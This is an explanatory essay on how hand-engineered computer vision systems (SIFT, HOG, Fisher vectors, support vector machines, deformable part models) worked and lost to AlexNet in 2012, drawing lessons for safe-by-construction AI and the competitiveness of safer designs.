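# What the fall of hand-engineered computer vision teaches about constructed AI

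## What is the difference between building an AI and training one?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, where they are, and how far away they are. For decades, researchers designed recognition systems largely by hand, choosing which patterns a program should measure in an image and, at first, also how it should use those measurements to decide what the image showed. Around 2012 they began to switch to neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure sets from examples, and within two years such networks dominated the main contests. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) recalls spending twelve years on an earlier textbook, which came out in 2018, after deep learning (training networks with many layers) had "eclipsed nearly all of the old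 methods".

The episode matters outside vision because researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, face a similar choice. Today's leading AI systems are trained networks, and their developers cannot tell what a system will do by reading the numbers inside it. Some researchers therefore want to build AI out of parts that people can read and check. Hand-designed vision systems are the obvious precedent for this approach, and they lost to trained networks.

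### Three ways to find a car

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. The task is to decide from those numbers whether the photograph contains a car.

One approach is to write down rules for recognising what is in a photograph. *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon's proposal for AI made of readable code, quotes the formula "Window + Car body + Wheels → Car", which comes from a study of what goes on inside a trained network. To use this as a rule, someone has to define a wheel in terms of pixels. It might be defined as a dark circle, but from an angle the circle is an ellipse, behind a kerb it is half an ellipse, and at night it may not be visible at all. Every exception needs another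 rule. Lazebnik's lecture slides, *Computer vision*, place attempts at such knowledge-based recognition in the 1970s and describe the ambitious ones as flowering "briefly and prematurely". The great merit of rules is that when the program gets a photograph wrong, an engineer can find the rule responsible and change it.

In another approach, people design the measurements, but the rule for the final decision is learned from data. Researchers write a procedure that computes a fixed set of numbers from the image, such as how strongly edges run in each direction in each region. These numbers are the image's features, and SIFT and HOG were the best-known ways of computing them. A classifier, a procedure that assigns an input to a category, then uses only these features. The simplest kind, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review of deep learning, multiplies each feature by a weight,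 adds the results and labels the image "car" if the sum passes a threshold.

Training sets the weights from data, so nobody has to choose them. Here the data is a collection of photographs that people have labelled "car" or "no car". Suppose a toy system has just two features, and a photograph of a car scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second. With starting weights of 0.25 and 0.2, the output is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, while the correct output for a car is 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared difference, which here gives ½ × (0.3 − 1)² = 0.245.

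The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. For this loss it is the difference (−0.7) times the feature, so −0.56 for the first weight and −0.35 for the second. Both are negative, so raising either weight a little would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.53 and 0.375, the sum rises to about 0.61 and the loss falls to about 0.075. In practice the computer averages the gradient over a small batch of photographs, takes a step, and repeats with the next batch until the loss stops falling. Researchers then measure the result on a test set of photographs not used in training, because a system that had only memorised its training examples would still score well on those.

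This fitting can only be as good as the features. Images of the same car from the front and the side differ in almost every pixel, while a car and a small van seen from the same angle may look nearly alike. LeCun and colleagues use the example of a white wolf and a Samoyed, a wolf-like white dog. A linear classifier divides its inputs with a single flat boundary, so it cannot classify such cases correctly from raw pixels. The features must leave out what is irrelevant (pose, lighting, background) and keep the small differences that distinguish one category from another. Designing features that did both took great skill and years of work.

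The remaining approach is to learn the features as well. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer below and passes it through a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without that function, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Pixels go in at the bottom and a score for "car" comes out at the top.

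Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each weight affects the loss, even a weight deep in the stack. If a small increase in a unit's output raises the loss by twice as much, and a small increase in a weight raises that unit's output by three times as much, then increasing the weight raises the loss by six times as much. The computer starts at the output and multiplies such factors backwards, layer by layer, until every weight has its gradient. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights at once. This is end-to-end learning, which uses one measured error to fit every stage from raw input to final output. In a pipeline, people design or fit each stage separately, and the final error is not used to correct the early stages.

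Most of the networks that matter for this history are convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position of the image. This reduces the number of weights. The first layer of the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each filter had 363 weights (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). A single unit connected to the whole 224-by-224 input would need 150,528. Because the filters are shared, one that responds to part of a wheel at the lower left also responds to it at the lower right. Between some of the layers, pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so a shift of a pixel or two makes little difference. No one writes a definition of a wheel for the network. According to LeCun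 and colleagues, the first layer of a trained network typically picks out edges, the next arrangements of edges, and later ones parts of familiar objects.

People still design much of such a system. They choose the number of layers and the size of the filters, and their decision to reuse filters across the image reflects what they know about photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues say convolutional networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". People also design the learning rule. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts hand-designed rules of inference with hand-designed rules for changing connections. Building and training are therefore better thought of as two ends of a scale. Systems differ in how much knowledge about cars people write down themselves and how much they leave to a procedure that extracts it from examples. They also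 differ in how they are repaired. An engineer who finds that a trained network misses cars at night has no faulty line to edit, and will usually collect more night photographs and train it again.

### The two benchmarks

Researchers compared these designs on shared collections of labelled photographs, and most of the evidence about what happened comes from two of them. The older is the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, or PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that ran from 2005 to 2012. It covered twenty classes, including car, bus, bicycle, cat, person, chair and potted plant. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by its organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes the classification task as "is there a car in the image?" and the detection task as "where are the cars". The 2012 contest gave entrants 11,540 annotated images for the main tasks, and 1,161 of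 those images contained a total of 2,364 cars.

Detection needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. PASCAL VOC divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and the result must exceed one half. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, a prediction of the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right shares 3,500 pixels out of 6,500, or 54%, and passes. A prediction 40 pixels too far to the right scores 43% and fails. Duplicates also fail, so five boxes on one car count as one correct detection and four false ones.

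A detector also gives each box a confidence score, and anyone using it must choose the minimum score to accept. A strict threshold gives high precision (most reported cars are real) but low recall (the detector misses many cars), and a loose one does the reverse. Average precision summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds in one number. Suppose the test photographs contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second and ¾ at the third. The detector misses the fourth car, which counts as 0. The average over the four cars is 2.75 ÷ 4, or about 69%.

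Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over all classes, so it can hide large differences between them. The University of Oxford's detector had the best score for cars in 2012, at 49.3%, but it scored 19.1% for chairs and 15.6% for potted plants. Its mean over the twenty classes works out at about 39%. Saying whether a photograph contained a car was much easier, and the best entry on that task scored 86.8%.

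The other benchmark is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which started in 2010. The 2012 contest had 1,000 categories, 1.2 million training images and another 150,000 images for validation and testing (ImageNet, 2012). The organisers withheld the labels for 100,000 of those 150,000. PASCAL VOC had only 21,738 images that year. ImageNet's main task was classification, and in 2013 the organisers added detection, with 200 classes and mAP as the score.

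At that scale nobody could afford to label every object in every picture, so each image has one official label. That creates a problem, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, illustrate with a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A system that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted an error only if none of them matched. Here is an invented test of four photographs:

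| Official label | Five guesses, most confident first | First guess correct? | Any of five correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoyed | Samoyed, papillon, Pomeranian, Arctic fox, Eskimo dog | yes | yes |
| strawberry | apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, orange | no | yes |
| sports car | convertible, racer, sports car, grille, car wheel | no | yes |
| minivan | ambulance, school bus, fire engine, tow truck, trailer truck | no | no |

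Three of the four first guesses are wrong, so the top-1 error is 75%. All five guesses are wrong only for the minivan, so the top-5 error is 25%. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the contest entries ranked in the same order on both measures and on a third, which penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. From 2012 they used top-5 error alone. For scale, the winning entry of 2010, a system with designed features, had a top-5 error of 28.2%.

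Both benchmarks score answers only. A system earns nothing for being readable, or for coming with a guarantee about when it will fail.

### Constructed AI, safety by construction and competitiveness

Constructed AI is AI whose working parts someone writes or specifies, so that people can read and check them, as opposed to parts that training alone produces. The writer can be a person or a language model. Segerie and Gédéon would have language models write most of the code, with each change reviewed before it enters the system, and they accept small trained networks for narrow jobs that plain code cannot do. The hand-written car rules would count as constructed AI. A pipeline with designed features and fitted weights falls somewhere between constructed and trained AI.

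A system is safe by construction if it has a safety property because of how it is built, and not only because it passed tests. A trivial example is a speed controller whose last instruction replaces any command above 30 km/h with 30. Reading the program is enough to establish that it cannot command 31, whatever the rest of the code does. Tests give weaker assurance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

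For harder properties, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the model to produce either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to. For an automatic brake, the world model would cover how the car slows on wet and dry roads, and the specification might cap the probability of hitting a pedestrian. The guarantee is only as good as the model, so if the model leaves out ice, the guarantee doesn't cover icy roads.

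Competitiveness is how close a safer method comes to the best available one in cost and performance. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates how well a system does the relevant tasks, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can be ready compared with its rivals. A rule-based car finder that matched a network's accuracy but took a hundred engineers ten years would be competitive on performance but not on cost or timing. Researchers also use the term "alignment tax", which markovial and Dakara define as the extra developer time, extra computation or lost performance that results from making a system safe.

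This matters because a safe design protects few people if everyone uses something else. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) observes that doing nothing is also "quite safe" but doesn't change what other developers do. Hubinger therefore asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could carry out each proposal without losing that lead, and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

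If designed vision lost to learned vision, should one expect designed safe AI to lose too? Krizhevsky and colleagues conclude from their own success that, given enough computation and data, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. Most of what people want from advanced AI seems to fit that description. Dalrymple and colleagues nonetheless think that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems without them. Segerie and Gédéon are more tentative. They consider it an open question, central to their plan, whether general and human-like performance requires large, densely connected networks or whether something modular and explainable could also achieve it.

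## How did a hand-engineered vision system work?

Five of the six teams in the main classification task of the 2012 ImageNet contest followed much the same plan, according to their descriptions on ImageNet's results page. A program described small patches of a photograph with lists of numbers, merged those lists into one very long list for the whole photograph, and passed that list to a simple classifier. To locate an object, a program moved a template across the photograph and scored every position. Researchers had spent more than a decade refining the components. Lazebnik's slides, *Computer vision*, list two of them, the SIFT descriptor and the deformable part model, in a personal top ten of "classical" vision papers.

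### SIFT

The system worked from the image gradient, which measures how brightness changes around a pixel. (This is different from the loss gradient, which training uses to adjust weights.) Suppose the pixel to the left has the value 100 and the one to the right 103, while the pixel above has 80 and the one below 84. The differences are 3 and 4, so the gradient is (3, 4). Its magnitude, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the strength of the edge. Its angle, 53.1° from the horizontal, gives the direction in which brightness changes fastest. If a brighter exposure adds 20 to every pixel, the differences and the gradient stay the same.

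In *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, Lowe (2004) used gradients to match an object across two photographs taken from different distances and angles. The method, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), first chooses places to describe, called keypoints. The program blurs the photograph by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next, which leaves details of roughly one size at each level. It then compares each pixel with 26 neighbours, eight on the same level and nine on each of the levels above and below. The pixel becomes a candidate keypoint if its value is higher than all of theirs or lower than all of theirs. A hubcap 20 pixels wide in one photograph and 40 pixels wide in another should therefore produce a keypoint in both, on different levels. The program measures a patch around each keypoint at the corresponding size, so the description is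 largely independent of the object's size in the picture.

The program then drops candidates that are too faint to detect reliably in a noisy image, and those along a straight edge, where neighboring points look alike. In Lowe's example, a photograph of 233 by 189 pixels, the program kept 536 of 832 candidates.

Next, the program gives each keypoint an orientation. It divides the full circle into 36 bins of 10° and adds each nearby pixel's gradient magnitude to the bin for the gradient's angle. The bin with the largest total gives the dominant orientation, and the program measures all later angles relative to it. If someone turns the photograph by 30°, the dominant orientation also turns by 30°, so the relative angles don't change. If another peak is at least 80% as high as the highest, the program creates another keypoint at the same spot with that orientation. Only about 15% of points get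 more than one orientation, but Lowe found that these extra keypoints made matching noticeably more stable.

To describe a keypoint, the program takes a 16 × 16 grid of gradient samples around it and divides the grid into 16 square cells of 4 × 4 samples each. Within each cell, it adds up the gradient magnitudes in each of eight directions, 45° apart. This gives eight numbers per cell, and the resulting 128 numbers are the SIFT descriptor.

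By design, a cell's eight numbers record how much edge runs in each direction but not where in the cell it lies, so an edge can move by up to four samples and still count towards the same total. Lowe took the idea from a model of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a given angle anywhere within a small area. Edelman, Intrator and Poggio had tested that model on computer-generated shapes of objects and animals. When they turned the shapes by 20°, comparing gradients at exact positions recognised them in 35% of cases, and allowing the positions to shift raised this to 94%.

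Two more steps reduce the effect of lighting. The program first divides each of the 128 numbers by the list's length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the only non-zero entries are 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the entries become 0.6 and 0.8. If the contrast doubles, the entries start as 6 and 8, the length is 10, and the result is the same. Uneven changes, such as glare on one side of a curved surface, can still inflate a few gradients, so the program lowers every value above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales the list to length 1. If all 128 numbers were equal, each would be about 0.09, so the limit affects only unusually strong edges.

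Lowe chose these constants by experiment. To set the grid size, he tilted flat images by 50°, added noise and counted how often a descriptor's nearest neighbour among 40,000 others was the correct match. A single histogram for the whole patch did very badly. Results improved up to 4 × 4 cells with eight directions, but a finer grid could make them worse because smaller cells tolerate less distortion. He chose the figure of 0.2 using photographs of the same solid objects under different lighting.

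To classify whole photographs, researchers usually skipped the keypoint search and instead computed descriptors at several sizes on a dense, regular grid, as Oxford did in 2012. A smooth patch of sky yields few keypoints but may still help distinguish an airliner from a bus.

### HOG

While SIFT describes a small patch, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) describes a whole object in a fixed, upright window. Dalal and Triggs introduced it in 2005 to find pedestrians. In the calculation shown in Ramalingam's lecture slides, *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients*, the window is 64 pixels wide and 128 high, and the program divides it into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which makes 8 columns and 16 rows. Each cell has nine bins, each 20° wide, covering gradient angles from 0° to 180°. Opposite directions share a bin, so a dark coat against a pale wall gives the same result as a pale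 coat against a dark wall.

Each pixel casts a vote weighted by its gradient magnitude. The pixel with gradient (3, 4) has magnitude 5 and angle 53.1°, which is 3.1° from the centre of the 50° bin and 16.9° from the centre of the 70° bin, the two nearest. The program splits the vote in proportion to closeness, so 16.9/20 of it, or about 4.2, goes to the 50° bin and 3.1/20, or about 0.8, goes to the 70° bin. Without this rule, an edge at 59° would count entirely as 50° and an edge at 61° entirely as 70°, so a pedestrian leaning over by two degrees could give the classifier quite different input. The program also splits votes between neighbouring cells for the same reason.

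The program then groups the cells into blocks of 2 × 2. Each block holds 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, which the program divides by their length as a vector, much as in SIFT. Each block starts one cell further on than the last, so blocks overlap. There are 7 positions across and 15 down, which gives 7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 numbers for the window. The cells alone hold only 1,152 numbers, but most cells belong to four blocks, so their numbers appear four times, each time scaled relative to different surroundings. If a person is half in shade, the gradients are strong on one side and weak on the other, and scaling each block separately reduces that difference.

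A linear classifier with 3,780 weights turns this list into a score. To search a photograph, the program moves the window in small steps, for example one cell at a time, and scores every position. It then shrinks the photograph and repeats the search, so that people close to the camera also fit the window. Several overlapping windows usually score highly for the same person, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring window and discards those that overlap it heavily. Ramalingam notes that the most important cells typically lie along the outline of the body, especially the head, shoulders and feet.

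The design's settings varied with the object being detected. A table by Dalal, which Ramalingam reproduces, lists separate settings for ten classes. Cars use a window of 104 by 56 pixels and 18 bins over the full circle. Cows also use 18 bins, while horses go back to nine bins over half the circle. Cars and bicycles also use different formulas for scaling the blocks.

### Bags of visual words and Fisher vectors

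A template works best when the object has a fairly constant outline. To decide whether a photograph contained a car anywhere, researchers preferred dense SIFT descriptors, but a linear classifier can't use these directly. It needs a list of fixed length in which each entry always means the same thing. A photograph with 10,000 patches yields 1.28 million numbers, a larger photograph yields more, and the entry that describes a wheel in one image can describe a tree in the next.

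The bag of visual words method has three steps, according to lecture slides from Qualcomm, which cite Sivic and Zisserman (2003) and Csurka and colleagues (2004) for it. The program extracts local descriptors, replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed dictionary, and counts how often each entry occurs. A clustering procedure builds the dictionary by taking many descriptors from training photographs and placing a chosen number of points among them so that most descriptors have a point nearby. Each point becomes a dictionary entry, called a "visual word". A visual word might correspond to a dark curve under a bright area, but nobody picks it for its meaning, and the procedure doesn't use the labels "car" and "no car".

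With a dictionary of four words, a photograph with ten patches might become the list (5, 3, 0, 2). A photograph of any size becomes four numbers, and the third number is always the count of the same kind of patch. Because the method ignores position, a car and a heap of its parts can have identical counts. Researchers partly fixed this with spatial pyramids, which repeat the calculation for regions of the image. Slides from Inria give a typical layout of eight regions (the whole image, its quarters and three strips), which makes the list eight times as long.

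Rounding each patch to its nearest word also loses detail, because two patches that share a word may still look rather different. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues proposed a richer encoding that replaces the dictionary with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to descriptors from many photographs. Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread along every dimension of the descriptor, and together the Gaussians describe what image patches are generally like. The Fisher vector of a photograph records how its patches deviate from this general model.

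A case with one number per descriptor shows the difference. Suppose a Gaussian has its centre at 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and a photograph has two patches that belong to it, with values 5 and 7. They lie 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations above the centre, so the average deviation is 1. The squares of those deviations, 0.25 and 2.25, average 1.25, while patches with the usual spread around the centre would average 1, so the excess is 0.25. Up to constant factors, the Fisher vector contains the 1 and the 0.25. A bag of visual words would record only that there were two such patches. (When a patch lies between several Gaussians, the method divides it among them in proportion to how well each one fits.)

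Each Gaussian thus contributes two numbers per descriptor dimension, so with K Gaussians and D dimensions, the Fisher vector has 2KD entries. Oxford's 2012 entry used 1,024 Gaussians and reported vectors of about 135,000 dimensions, so D was about 135,000 ÷ 2,048, or 66. SIFT has 128 numbers, so the team must have shortened it. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which replaces a list of numbers with a smaller set of weighted sums that preserve most of the variation. The Inria slides recommend it because the Gaussians model a descriptor's dimensions as varying independently, and SIFT's do not. The Oxford team doesn't mention this step in its abstract, but does report adding each patch's coordinates to its descriptor. If they reduced SIFT to 64 numbers and added two coordinates, D is 66 and the vector has exactly 135,168 entries.

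Oxford computed one such vector from SIFT and another from colour statistics and joined them, so each photograph became about 270,000 numbers, more than the 196,608 in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The encoding rearranged the photograph's contents, without compressing them, so that a very simple classifier could use them. *Compressed Fisher Vectors for Large-Scale Image Classification* lists excellent results with linear classifiers that need little compute among the encoding's main advantages.

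### The linear support vector machine

The classifier on top was usually a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It classifies photographs in the same way as the simple classifier in the two-feature car example, but its training uses a different loss. For a training photograph with score s and label y, where y is +1 for "car" and −1 for "no car", the loss is max(0, 1 − ys). A car with a score of 1.3 has a loss of 0. A car with a score of 0.4 is on the correct side of zero but still has a loss of 0.6, and one with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5.

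Training minimises ½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of these losses), where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights and C is a constant that people choose. The losses push each example's score beyond +1 or −1. The ½‖w‖² term favours small weights, which widens the gap between the two groups, because the distance between the +1 and −1 boundaries is 2/‖w‖. Only the photographs on the edge of this gap or inside it determine the weights, and these are the "support vectors" that give the method its name.

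Engineers liked this method because two teams that train on the same features with the same C should get the same classifier, since the quantity they minimise is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl and has no false valleys. Training a network with many layers does not guarantee the same result.

The teams trained a thousand SVMs, each to separate one category from all the rest. Oxford's SVMs used 270,000 features, so together they had about 270 million weights, while the neural network in the same contest had 60 million parameters. The hand-engineered system therefore had more numbers fitted from labelled examples, but they were all in its last layer.

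### Deformable part models

A single HOG template is rigid, so it can't adjust when an object's parts move, as they often do. When a cyclist pulls a wheelie, for example, the front wheel no longer lines up with its position in the template. In 1973, Fischler and Elschlager had suggested representing an object as a set of parts joined by springs. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues turned this idea into a competitive detector, the deformable part model (DPM), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*.

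Their model of an object has a coarse template for the whole, the root filter, and several part filters that work at twice the resolution. For a face, the root could cover the outline, and the parts could cover the eyes, nose and mouth. Each filter is a grid of weights that the program multiplies with the HOG features under it, and the sum is the filter's response. Every part also has an anchor, its normal position relative to the root, and pays a cost for moving away from it. The score of an arrangement is

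score = R₀ + Σ Rᵢ − Σ dᵢ · (dxᵢ, dyᵢ, dxᵢ², dyᵢ²) + b

where R₀ is the root's response, Rᵢ the response of part i at its chosen place, dxᵢ and dyᵢ its displacement from the anchor, and dᵢ four coefficients that set the stiffness of its spring. The constant b makes the scores of different models comparable.

Suppose the coefficients for a wheel are (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), the values Felzenszwalb and colleagues use at the start of training. The wheel filter's response is 0.5 at its anchor. Two cells to the right, the response is 1.4 and the penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, which leaves 1.0. Three cells to the right, the response is 1.5 but the penalty is 0.9, which leaves 0.6. The best position is therefore two cells to the right, and the wheel adds 1.0 to the score.

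The program makes this choice for every part at every possible position of the root. Each part has a spring only to the root, so the program can find each part's best place separately. If the parts constrained one another, the search would take far too long. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of parts times the number of positions. On a desktop computer of the time, the detector took about two seconds per photograph.

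Springs cannot turn the side view of a bicycle into a front view, so the model contains several components, each with its own root and parts, and takes the highest score among them. Felzenszwalb and colleagues used two components with six parts each. In *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012) reported that a later release had six components with eight parts each, or 54 templates per class including the roots. They also questioned how much the movable parts contributed.

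The hardest problem was training. The PASCAL photographs had a box around each object, but nobody had marked where the wheels were. Felzenszwalb and colleagues saw an advantage in this as well as a saving, because people might mark parts that are poor guides for a detector. They treated the positions as latent variables, meaning unknowns that the training procedure must fill in, and called their method a latent SVM. It alternates between two steps:

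1. Keep the filters and spring coefficients fixed. In each training photograph of a car, find the arrangement of parts that scores highest, and treat it as correct for now.
2. Keep those arrangements fixed, and fit the filters and coefficients as in an ordinary SVM.

Better filters find better arrangements, which produce better filters. In photographs without a car, though, every possible arrangement has to score low, so the program keeps searching over all of them during the second step. This preserves the bowl shape, because the maximum of several linear functions is convex. A background photograph can supply 100,000 windows, too many to use at once, so the program keeps a working set of windows that the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong. It retrains on this set, drops the easy windows and looks for new mistakes.

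The alternation can still settle on a bad solution if it starts from one, so the designers also specified how to initialize the model. They sorted the training boxes by the ratio of width to height and split them into equal groups, one for each component. They trained a plain root filter for each group, then placed six rectangles one after another over the regions where that filter had its strongest weights, and used enlarged copies of those regions as the first part filters. They also required the model to be symmetric about its vertical axis. Training determined the rest, sometimes with odd results. Many of the cats in the training photographs showed only their faces, so one component of the cat model became a cat-face detector, and its boxes were too small whenever the rest of the cat was visible.

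The same group also redesigned HOG. A cell's nine totals, scaled separately for each of the four blocks that contain it, make 36 numbers. Using statistical analysis, the group found that 11 weighted sums captured practically all the information in them. They used the pattern in those sums to design by hand a simpler list of 13 numbers that performed equally well. They then designed a list of 31 that distinguished dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones and did better on most classes.

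### Oxford's 2012 entry, stage by stage

ImageNet also ran a localisation task in 2012, in which a system had to name the main object and draw a box around it. Oxford's entry combined nearly all the techniques described so far, and the team's abstract on ImageNet's results page gives their order.

The system first extracted SIFT and colour descriptors densely at several scales, added the coordinates of each patch, and encoded the result as two Fisher vectors. For the 1.2 million training photographs, those vectors would have taken up about 1.3 terabytes at four bytes per number. The team compressed them with product quantisation, which cuts a long vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook. With eight numbers per piece and 256 entries in the codebook, each piece shrinks from 32 bytes to one. A thousand linear SVMs, one per category,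 then scored each photograph. The team trained them with stochastic sub-gradient descent, which is closely related to the procedure used to train neural networks.

Next, the system searched for boxes. For each category, it ran a DPM detector on only the 5,000 photographs with the highest classification scores. Oxford used the detectors "without parts", so they had root filters but no movable filters for parts such as wheels or heads. The team used a semi-supervised procedure to collect additional boxes from the training set for training the detectors.

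The system then cropped each photograph to its best box, computed SIFT and colour Fisher vectors again inside the crop, and scored them with another set of classifiers. Every shortlisted photograph then had three scores for a category: one for the whole image, one from the detector and one for the crop. A final SVM for each category combined the three into a single score, which the system used to reorder the shortlist.

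For its best submission, the team then used results on the validation photographs to choose between the final SVM's scores and those of the original classifiers. On the plain classification task, everything the team added after the original classifiers reduced its error only from 27.3% to 27.0%. On localisation, combining the detectors with the original classifiers' scores gave an error of 52.9%, and the later stages reduced it to 50.0%.

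The shortlist illustrates a general weakness of pipelines. With 100,000 test photographs and 1,000 categories, a photograph would appear on 50 shortlists on average. If it was left off the shortlist for its true category, the detector for that category never ran on it, and no later stage could recover the correct answer.

Other teams made different choices within the same plan. The University of Tokyo's group trained classifiers on four kinds of feature, then fitted weights for adding up their scores. The University of Jena's group, which entered a separate task on telling dog breeds apart, wanted to describe the head in particular. The training data did not mark heads, so the group could not train a standard detector. Instead, it wrote a rule that looked for circles that might be eyes and noses and accepted three that formed a triangle. The rule found a large share of the heads, but the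 group reported that it failed with dark fur, in bad light and when the head was outside the picture.

### What people designed and what the data determined

"Hand-engineered" is therefore only partly accurate as a name for these systems. Jena's rule about circles is hand-engineering in the full sense, but most stages of Oxford's entry contained numbers that a program had fitted to data:

| Stage of Oxford's entry | What people chose | What a program fitted | Aim of the fitting |
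|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT descriptors | cells, directions, limit of 0.2 | nothing | none |
| Fisher vectors | 1,024 Gaussians | centres, spreads and sizes of the Gaussians | describe typical patches, without labels |
| Compression | length of pieces, size of codebook | codebook entries | lose little detail |
| Image classifiers | linear form | about 270 million weights | separate each category from the rest |
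| Detectors | HOG features, window shapes | root filters | separate objects from background |
| Crop classifiers | same kinds of feature as above | weights | separate each category from the rest, inside boxes |
| Final SVM | which three scores to combine | a few weights per category | improve the final ranking |

The last column shows how these hybrids differed from end-to-end learning. Each stage had its own objective, and the system's final errors changed only the last stage. Suppose the system confused a Samoyed with a white wolf because eight edge directions per cell could not capture the difference in their fur. The final SVM could reweight the three scores it received, but it could not add a direction to SIFT or concentrate more Gaussians on fur-like patches. More photographs of Samoyeds would improve the classifiers' weights, but SIFT would remain as Lowe had published it.

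The DPM went further towards joint training, since a single loss determined its root filters, part filters, springs and part positions together. That loss did not cover HOG or anything after the score. Felzenszwalb and colleagues separately fitted the final coordinates of the box and another classifier that adjusted each detection according to which other objects the photograph seemed to contain. Wan, Eigen and Fergus (2014) point out in *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network...* that non-maximum suppression was not part of training and that any settings it had were tuned by hand.

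The mathematics did not require this separation. In *Deep Fisher Kernels*, Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert described the whole classification pipeline, from the gradient filter through SIFT's pooling and the Gaussians to the SVM, as a chain of alternating linear and non-linear operations, like a neural network. They then learned the Gaussians end to end. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues showed that each step of DPM detection corresponds to a layer of a convolutional network, and that a part with a spring is a generalised form of pooling. Wan and colleagues used a single loss to train features, parts and non-maximum suppression together. All of this work appeared in 2014, after a neural network had won the ImageNet contest.

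Until then, only researchers adjusted the features in response to errors. Lowe tried several grid sizes and picked the best, Dalal compared settings class by class, and Felzenszwalb and colleagues studied the statistics of HOG and rewrote it. A researcher can adjust perhaps a dozen settings this way. The first layer of the 2012 network alone had 34,848 filter weights, and gradient descent adjusted all of them at every step. The researchers' experiments also did not always test the task the features were later used for. Lowe tuned most of SIFT's settings on 32 images and artificially rotated, rescaled and distorted copies of them. The settings therefore suited finding the same picture again, but Oxford then used SIFT to tell a thousand categories apart.

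## What happened when learned networks entered the contests?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest under the name SuperVision. Their system, now called AlexNet, was a convolutional network that learned all of its features from pixels. It won the classification task with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The best hand-engineered entry, from the University of Tokyo's ISI group, had an error of 26.2%.

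SuperVision's 15.3% error depended on extra training photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. With only the supplied data, its error was 16.4% in ImageNet's official table, compared with 26.2% for Tokyo. That gap is nearly 10,000 of the 100,000 test photographs, too large to be due to chance. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test photographs and found 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0–16.8% for SuperVision and 25.7–26.7% for Tokyo. Averaging doesn't explain the gap either. SuperVision averaged five networks to reach 16.4%, but Tokyo also added up the scores of several classifiers, and a single Toronto network had an error of 18.2%.

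The engineered systems had barely improved in the previous year. ImageNet (2011) names Xerox's research centre (XRCE) as that year's classification winner, using compressed Fisher vectors, with an error of 25.8%. The 2012 figure of 26.2% is slightly worse, but the organisers had changed some of the categories, so it doesn't show that the methods had got worse. The 2010 test set allows a cleaner comparison because its labels are public. On those photographs, the 2010 contest winner had an error of 28.2%, the best engineered system published afterwards had 25.7%, and AlexNet had 17.0%. Individual teams still improved. Tokyo's error fell from 36.0% in 2011 to 26.2% in 2012, but that only brought it roughly level with the 2011 winner.

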